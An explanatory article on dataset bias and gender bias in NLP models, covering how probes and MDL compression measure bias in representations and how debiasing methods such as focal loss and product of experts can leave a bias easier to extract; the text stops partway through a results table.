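# Dataset Bias and Social Bias: Why Debiasing a Model Can Make a Bias Easier to Extract

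## What are dataset bias and social bias?

Debiasing means changing how a machine-learning model learns, or what it learns from, so that it stops relying on an unwanted pattern in its training data. Researchers usually judge the result by the model's predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, also examined the vectors the model computes on the way to a prediction. They found that as the predictions became less biased, the bias tended to become easier to extract from the vectors. In one experiment, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another tended to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences used the same words. Debiasing raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on cases designed to make that shortcut fail, but it also made shared wording easier to extract from the vectors. A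 score for this ease of extraction, which they call compression, rose from 3.2 to 4.9. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, made a similar comparison for gender bias. They found that some debiasing methods made gender easier to extract from the vectors and others made it harder, and left the reason for the difference to future work.

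### A model in two parts

Both papers worked with BERT or close relatives of it. A model of this family first learns general regularities of English from a large body of text. Researchers then continue its training on labelled examples of a single task, a step they call fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov write the finished classifier as one function inside another:

f(x) = F(R(x))

Here x is the input text. R turns it into a vector, the representation, and F, the classification head, turns the vector into a label. In Orgad and colleagues' occupation experiment, the head is a single linear layer, so it scores each possible label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The representation can therefore contain information that doesn't affect the prediction, because the head may give it no weight. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small separate classifier that they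 train on the vectors. The split between representation and head explains how biased vectors and unbiased predictions can coexist, but not why debiasing would make the bias easier to extract from the vectors.

### Dataset bias

Most of Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments concern natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

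The example comes from the instructions to the roughly 2,500 crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels, which produced 570,152 sentence pairs in total. A successor, MNLI, has around 430,000 pairs, collected in much the same way but, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes, with premises from a range of written and spoken genres.

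People who have to invent contradictions fall back on habits, and those habits can reveal the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It still chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction. In SNLI, "cat" was too, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. The wording of the instructions also seems to have influenced the writers, since "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

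Full models, which do see the premise, appear to rely on the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder in other ways too. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that no individual example is incorrect. The problem is that some features occur disproportionately often with one label. A dataset bias is a correlation between an input feature and the label that results from how people built the dataset and doesn't hold on other data.

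Word overlap is the other standard case. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge." If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it. A model that equates overlap with entailment gets the first pair right and the second wrong. The MNLI training set has few examples that would correct this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which full overlap goes with entailment and only 261 in which it does not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

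To test for this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set with many cases where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. It covers three related heuristics. The broadest treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise, in any order. A narrower one, the subsequence heuristic, treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored far below chance on the pairs where the heuristics fail. It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

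The third training set, FEVER, is for fact verification and holds about 180,000 claims paired with evidence, generated from Wikipedia (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019). The model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always guessing the same label. Much of the bias again came from negation. When a training claim contained "did not", its label was "refutes" 83% of the time, because annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones.

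Schuster and colleagues built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, that removes this clue. For example, the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" came with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. They added an opposite claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and invented evidence that he never went. Each claim is supported by its own evidence and refuted by the other's, which gives four pairs. Every claim now appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. They turned 239 original pairs into 956 this way. BERT's accuracy dropped from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

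### Social bias

Social bias means treating people differently, or making stereotyped associations, based on an attribute such as gender or race. Orgad and colleagues studied gender bias in two tasks.

One task is predicting a person's occupation from a biography. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The opening sentence of each biography states the occupation, which serves as the label, and the model has to predict it from the rest. In their made-up example, "she" graduated with honours and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the right answer is nurse. They treat gender as binary and infer it from the pronouns, a simplification they acknowledge.

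De-Arteaga and colleagues measure bias as a gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies minus the same share for men. A classifier that looked only at which words occur recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who searched with it would see a larger share of men than the original pool contained, and the simulations suggest that each round of such filtering would widen the imbalance. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not close them. A separate classifier could still guess gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

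The other task is coreference resolution, which means working out which phrases refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one example, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was busy. The pronoun refers to the physician either way, but only "he" fits the stereotype, which Zhao and colleagues took from US labour statistics. They count a system as biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. Three quite different systems did, by an average of 21.1 points of F1, a score that combines the share of true links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct. Although failing WinoBias shows that a system is biased, a system that passes may still be biased. Rudinger and colleagues published a similar test, Winogender,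 in a 2018 paper with the same main title, and found that the bias for each occupation tracked employment figures.

These results all concern bias in a model's predictions, which Orgad and colleagues call extrinsic. They call bias in the model's representations intrinsic. Different measures of extrinsic bias can disagree. Besides performance gaps, they use three other measures. "Independence" compares the model's predictions for one gender with its predictions for everyone. "Separation" makes the same comparison among people with the same true occupation. "Sufficiency" compares true occupations across genders among people to whom the model gives the same label.

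An intrinsic measure might be the distance between the vectors for "nurse" and "woman", or a probe's success at recovering gender. Orgad and colleagues caution that without a concrete task in which someone loses out, the harm is only theoretical. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also apply to dataset bias. A score on HANS is an extrinsic measure, and how easily word overlap can be extracted from the vectors is an intrinsic one.

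### Two different faults, one overlapping vocabulary

Relying on word overlap to predict entailment is a fault because the correlation between the two doesn't hold in every text. Social bias can be a fault even where the correlation holds. In the labour statistics behind WinoBias, 90% of nurses are women, so new data from the same labour market would support a model's association of nurses with women. But a female surgeon whom a classifier overlooks is still disadvantaged, partly because of her gender. A challenge set that breaks the correlation is therefore enough to expose a dataset bias, while identifying a social bias also requires somebody to compare the results for different groups of people and decide that the gap is unacceptable.

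Researchers often treat dataset bias and social bias together. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, use "label bias" for any feature whose relation to the label changes substantially between training and use. Their examples range from gender and age in automated hiring to negation words and lexical overlap, and they say that relying on such features may harm fairness or generalisation. This definition fits HANS better than the surgeon examples, because the link between gender and occupation may not change at all. Zhao and colleagues also mix the two kinds of bias when they describe the gendered cues in their own task as "spurious". A dataset bias can also contain a social bias. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found gender, racial and religious stereotypes in the sentences SNLI's crowd workers wrote.

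Dataset bias and social bias routinely overlap in image classification. In one standard task, a model predicts whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026), like many earlier papers, treats being male as the spurious attribute because blond men are rare in the data. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. A model that misses blond men has a dataset bias, since another collection might contain plenty of them. The same error is also a social bias, since the model works less well for some people because of their gender.

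### What makes a correlation spurious?

A spurious correlation is, loosely, one that a model should not treat as enough to decide the label. Researchers disagree about which correlations those are. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broadest answer, which is that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious in a language-understanding task. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which tends to go with praise. A competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. For a task with two labels, their condition is that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, so that no word alone makes either label more likely.

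Gardner and colleagues also model how data drifts away from this ideal. Suppose a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, and whenever "amazing" turns up with a negative label, throws the example back with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the expected share with a positive label is 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share converges on the skewed value. Gardner and colleagues list social bias as one possible cause of such skew, along with priming by the instructions. When they tested SNLI for skew, they found many more suspect words than earlier studies had, including ordinary words like "for" and "to", which skew towards the neutral label. A fine-tuned model had learned the pattern. It gave the associated label 7.9 to 14.7 points more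 probability for strongly skewed words than for weakly skewed ones, depending on the label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together very different kinds of correlation. In reviews by people who happen to like pizza, such as "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the relation between "pizza" and the sentiment counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing the feature does not change the label. A correlation that exists despite such invariance is spurious in the causal sense, and it is fragile because other reviewers may have different tastes.

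Eisenstein also shows that real data could rarely meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. In a toy grammar of three-part sentences (a subject, a linking verb that may carry a negation, and an adjective), the verb and the adjective are both uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. A larger grammar would need more such coincidences. Even with that balance, changing either "wasn't" or "delicious" reverses the sentence's meaning, although neither word predicts anything alone. Correlation is necessary for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, but it doesn't establish that the feature is spurious, so someone who knows the task has to say which features ought to matter.

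This disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they concede that "amazing" is a useful clue for anyone who only wants to sort reviews correctly. Eisenstein wants to know which correlations will not hold in other settings. The causal view is more useful for comparing the two kinds of bias because it separates them in the tasks described above. Swapping "she" for "he" in a biography should not change the predicted occupation, so gender is an irrelevant feature there. Adding "not" to a hypothesis will often change the correct label, so negation is a necessary feature, even though it cannot determine the label by itself.

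## How is bias inside a model measured?

HANS and WinoBias test only a model's predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov, as well as Orgad and colleagues, used probes to measure how easily word overlap or gender can still be recovered from the model's representations.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know how much a model fine-tuned on MNLI still encodes about negation. They freeze the model's weights so that later steps can't change them, and remove the classification head. Then they run sentence pairs through the model and store one vector per pair. In BERT, this is the vector for a special marker at the start of every input. The head would normally use this vector to choose a label.

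Next, each vector needs a label for the property, which Mendelson and Belinkov assigned using simple rules. A pair is positive for negation if the hypothesis contains at least one of 27 words, among them "no", "never", "empty" and contractions ending in "n't". The rule ignores meaning, so a double negative counts the same as a single one, and it also ignores negation in the premise. A pair is positive for word overlap if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

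For the biographies, Orgad and colleagues used the gender of the person described as the probe's label. For coreference, they masked the pronoun in each WinoBias sentence, took the vector for the occupation word, and labelled it with the occupation's stereotypical gender. The coreference probe therefore tests whether the vector for "nurse" carries a stereotype, not whether the model has inferred the gender of a particular nurse.

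The researchers then balance the classes, because few hypotheses contain a negation word and a probe that always predicted "no negation" would look accurate. Mendelson and Belinkov kept all the positive pairs and randomly drew an equal number of negative ones, so chance accuracy is 50%. Their training sets ranged from 4,438 pairs for the subsequence heuristic in SNLI to 126,232 for negation in MNLI.

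Finally, they train the probe on most of the vectors and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes

p(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b. If the probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector is enough to recover the property. A linear classification head could pick it up in the same way.

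### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the obvious score for a probe, but a high score may reflect the probe more than the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. On vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer, which can learn more complicated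 rules, got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control accuracy its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

Control tasks have their own problems. They give each word only one tag, although a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task doesn't look like natural language and that a pure memorizer does best at it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Word overlap and negation, as Mendelson and Belinkov define them, are properties of sentence pairs.

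Accuracy also can't differ much between models that score near the top of the scale. In the word-overlap experiment, debiasing raised compression from 3.2 to 4.9 but raised the probe's accuracy only from 88.8% to 93.0%.

### Paying for labels in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard the property is to learn. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a model, sending a label with K possible values takes log₂ K bits, so a yes-or-no label takes one. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. This is the usual loss for training a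 classifier, expressed in bits.

The difficulty is that Bob has no trained probe, and sending him its weights would cost bits too. Voita and Titov get around this with an online code:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels at the full price, without a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They use the same starting weights and procedure, so they end up with the same probe.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, which it has not trained on.
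4. They both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it for the next block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total cost is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Compression compares this with the cost of sending everything without a probe:

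compression = n log₂ K / L_online

Consider two models, A and B, and a probing dataset of 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels in four blocks. The losses here are invented.

| Labels in block | Labels already used for training | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.2 | 40 |
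| 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.1 | 60 |
| **1,000** | | | **360** | | **240** |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so compression is 1,000/360, or about 2.8, for model A and 1,000/240, or about 4.2, for model B. The property is easier to extract from B because its probe needs only 200 labels to reach the loss that A's probe reaches after 400. Both final probes could classify, for example, 97% of new examples correctly, since accuracy depends only on whether the right label gets more than half the probability. Compression also increases when a probe is more confident in its correct answers. Half of the 120-bit difference between the models comes from the last block, where both probes have had plenty of training.

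Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed far more data to do so. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They also tried a second code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights, and got similar results.

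### Reading a compression score

Compression scores can't be compared directly across datasets. The labels in the first block are never compressed, so no model in the example above could score more than 10, even if the probe became perfect after 100 labels. Voita and Titov used a first block of 0.1% of the data. Mendelson and Belinkov used 2%, because training on the first fractions of their smaller datasets was unstable, and Orgad and colleagues adopted the same schedule. A 2% first block limits compression to 50 for a yes-or-no property. Dataset size also affects the score, because a probe learns more from 2% of a large dataset than from 2% of a small one.

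Networks with random weights provide a baseline, since they have learned nothing. Such a network scores about 1.4 on Mendelson and Belinkov's overlap probes and 5.61 on Orgad and colleagues' biographies. The second score is probably higher because the biographies are full of pronouns, and traces of them survive even when random weights mix the input. A score of 4 would therefore be above the baseline for word overlap but below it for gender in biographies. Scores can be used to compare two models on the same probing dataset, but scores from different datasets can't show that a model encodes gender more strongly than overlap.

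Compression can fall below 1, although Mendelson and Belinkov give 1 as the lowest possible score. If a probe learns a pattern that doesn't hold for the next block, it will make confident mistakes, and each mistake takes more than the one bit Alice would have used without a probe. This happened in Orgad and colleagues' coreference experiment, where they introduced the occupations gradually so that the probe always faced some it had not seen. A random network scored 0.83 and a pretrained one 0.96. These scores mean that what the probe learned about some occupations did not help it with others.

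### Association tests on embeddings

Before probes of this kind, researchers often measured intrinsic bias by comparing distances between word vectors, or embeddings. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male names and female names. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, the test first measures how much closer each target word w is to A than to B:

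s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, relative to the spread among all the target words:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

If s averages 0.06 for career words and −0.02 for family words, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large.

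WEAT requires a single vector for each word, but in BERT and similar models a word's vector depends on the sentence. CEAT, a later version by Guo and Caliskan, draws many sentences for each word and calculates a WEAT effect size for many combinations of the resulting vectors. It then averages the effect sizes, giving noisier results less weight. Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 Reddit sentences per word. They tested only the association of career and family with male and female names, because they found no bias in the pretrained model with any other word list.

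These tests involve no training, so no probe can memorise the labels. But they measure something narrower than extractability. If a model encoded gender but kept career and family words equally close to both sets of names, the effect size would be zero, even though a probe could still recover gender easily. In the occupation task, CEAT showed no difference between models whose compression scores differed widely. Orgad and colleagues suggest this is partly because they computed compression on the same biographies as the extrinsic measures, while CEAT used unrelated text. Another reason they suggest is that names and words like "lady" also carry information about class and culture, which makes it hard to isolate gender.

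### How reliable are probes?

An accurate probe can still partly measure the wrong thing. Klein (2026) explains this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with two scores for a property T, which is either 0 or 1. One score equals T, and the other equals T + αN, where N is a correlated attribute and α is less than 1. Both rank every positive example above every negative one, so they are equally accurate, but only the second changes when N does.

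Klein trained probes to distinguish surgeons from nurses, using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the real proportions in the biographies. A language model then rewrote test biographies to change only the person's gender. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models Klein studied, the rewrites shifted the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe, although the probes were equally accurate. When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation between gender and occupation, little of the net shift remained.

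A bias probe can have the reverse problem and detect the task label instead of the bias. Most MNLI pairs with full word overlap are entailments, so a probe for overlap could beat chance by detecting entailment, which any good model has to represent. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their data for overlap but not for the task label. In a footnote, they report finding the same trends when they split the data by label, which makes this an unlikely explanation of their main result. The biographies Orgad and colleagues used had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so the probe could not infer a person's gender from their occupation.

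When a probe fails, the reason may be a lack of evidence in the texts. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse datasets in which only a fraction α of the texts contain any sign of gender. (This α is unrelated to Klein's.) They score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so that 0.5 is chance. In their model, the best possible score is

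AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the distance between the two groups' vectors relative to their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text contains a sign of gender. When neither does, the probe can only guess. When α is 0.3, the AUC can't exceed 0.755, even if s is so large that the probe makes no mistakes on the other pairs. The same model would score almost 1.0 on a benchmark where every sentence contains "he" or "she".

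Small samples make this worse. The smallest α that an audit can detect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so signs that are half as common require four times as many texts. Hai and Li argue that when α is below that threshold, an auditor should call the test underpowered rather than call the model unbiased. This problem affects gender more than word overlap, which is either present or absent in the wording of every pair.

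Probes may also fail on data unlike their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency performed 37.9% worse on texts from other collections, apparently because they relied on the texts' language and topic. Compression doesn't test for this, because all the blocks come from one dataset.

Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately, without consulting the model's own predictions. In one experiment Belinkov describes, a property had the same value in all of the model's training examples, so it was useless for the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's vectors. Similarly, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that a probe could identify the gender of the name at the end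 of a message with up to 71.7% accuracy, although the name had no effect on the model's output. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found vectors in object-counting image models that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

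## What happened to dataset biases inside debiased models?

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT normally and with several debiasing methods, then probed each version for word overlap and negation. All of the methods use a second classifier, the bias-only model, which is deliberately too weak to do the task properly. It succeeds mainly on training examples that a shortcut can solve, so researchers can use its predictions to find those examples and reduce their influence on the main model. They discard the bias-only model after training.

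### Building a bias-only model

Researchers who know the bias can build it into the bias-only model by hand. For fact verification, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* uses a classifier that takes only the claim as input. For word overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov used a bias-only model with five features of each sentence pair: whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, whether it forms a complete grammatical unit there, how many words the two share, and how similar their word vectors are. The first two are essentially the properties that the overlap and subsequence probes test for.

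Two other approaches don't need a description of the bias. Utama and colleagues trained a full-size BERT on a small random sample of the data. They had first tested how quickly BERT learns shortcuts by adding a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In most of these, the number matched the label. Early in training, the model got almost every test example right when the number matched the label and almost every one wrong when it didn't. A model trained on little data is therefore a fair detector of shortcuts. Its predictions also have to be confident, so Utama and colleagues trained it on the small sample several times over. Mendelson and Belinkov used samples of 2,000 examples for MNLI, 3,000 for SNLI and 500 for FEVER.

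In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) kept all the data but used a smaller network as their bias-only model. This was TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI, against 84% for BERT. On HANS, it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right but only 0.4% of the others, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

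Sanh and colleagues then sorted 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 46% it had predicted contradiction, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. In 51% it had predicted entailment, mostly where the two sentences shared at least five words. TinyBERT had learned both well-known biases although nobody had specified them in advance. It may have learned others too, since words like "dull" and "boring" also seemed to make it predict contradiction.

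### Four ways to use its predictions

The simplest method is example reweighting. If p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the correct label, the loss for one example is

loss = −(1 − p_b) log p_m

An example that the bias-only model gets right with 90% confidence counts a tenth as much as it otherwise would. Schuster and colleagues had earlier reweighted FEVER using the phrases in its claims. Weighting by 1 − p_b comes from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), which used it as a baseline for its own methods.

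Debiased focal loss, which *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* introduced, adds an exponent:

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives the reweighting above. Larger values reduce the weight of easy examples more. At γ = 2, the usual setting, an example with p_b = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its weight.

Both methods need some examples on which the bias-only model does badly. Clark and colleagues built a dataset where an added token almost always ruled out one of the three labels but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% nearly every time, so the examples got about the same weight and reweighting performed poorly.

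Product of experts handles that case better, because it uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all the labels. During training, the prediction is

p = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

Here p_b and p_m are sets of probabilities, one per label. The formula multiplies them label by label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model so that this combined prediction is correct. If the bias-only model already predicts the right label confidently, the main model has little to learn from the example, but if the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model has to outweigh it.

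The three researchers behind the small-sample method also proposed confidence regularisation. As Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, describe it, a "teacher" with the same architecture as the main model first trains in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities p_t wherever the bias-only model does well:

target for label j = p_t(j)^(1 − β) / Σₖ p_t(k)^(1 − β)

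β is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. When β is near 0, the target is simply the teacher's prediction. When β is near 1, all the labels get nearly equal targets. The main model learns to reproduce these targets, so it still trains on the biased examples but learns to be less sure about them. Utama and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that other methods caused. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%.

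To compare the methods, take an invented example of two sentence pairs that both have full word overlap, where one is an entailment and the other is neutral. For both pairs, the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the main model gives entailment 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. The teacher gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The numbers below measure how strongly each method pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. In ordinary training, this is 1 minus the probability the main model already gives that label.

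| Training method | Entailed pair | Neutral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.03 | 0.62 |

All four debiasing methods make the neutral pair count for far more than the entailed one. Product of experts also gives the neutral pair a stronger training signal than ordinary training does. The number for confidence regularisation is negative because the main model is already slightly more confident than its target of 0.47.

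### No penalty for encoding the bias

All of these formulas use only the main model's final probabilities, so they don't penalize the model for encoding word overlap in its representation.

Product of experts can even reward a model for tracking the bias, as it did on another of Clark and colleagues' artificial datasets. One token in the hypothesis usually revealed the label, and a second token showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model read only the first. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it one third. The main model had learned to subtract the bias-only model's likely answer from its own, which it could only do by tracking the first token.

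Researchers could have penalised the encoding directly with adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to recover the unwanted feature from the representation and the main model learns to make it fail. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* argues against this because the features that give away a label may also be needed for the task, and notes that an earlier adversarial method had lowered accuracy on the harder part of SNLI. Clark and colleagues similarly say that the biases they study involve features "essential to the overall task", unlike attributes such as gender and ethnicity that others had tried to remove.

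### Word overlap in MNLI

Mendelson and Belinkov combined these objectives with different bias-only models, retrained everything in one codebase and ran each version with five random seeds. They trained the main and bias-only models together in some versions and the bias-only model first in others. The table gives means and standard deviations on MNLI. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the pairs built for one heuristic, counting only those where the heuristic fails.

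| Training method | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 ± 0.0 | – | 1.4 ± 0.0 | – |
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 ± 0.0 | – | 1.9 ± 0.0 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| Focal loss, joint | Hand-chosen features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 9.7 | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 6.6 |
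| Product of experts, joint | Hand-chosen features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 4.8 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | Small sample | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| Focal loss | Small sample | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 57.1 ± 13.0 | 3.9 ± 0.2 | 38.4 ± 16.4 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 6.9 |
| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 5.8 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 9.6 |
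| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 5.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 ± 4.2 |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 6.6 | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 27.2 ± 5.2 |

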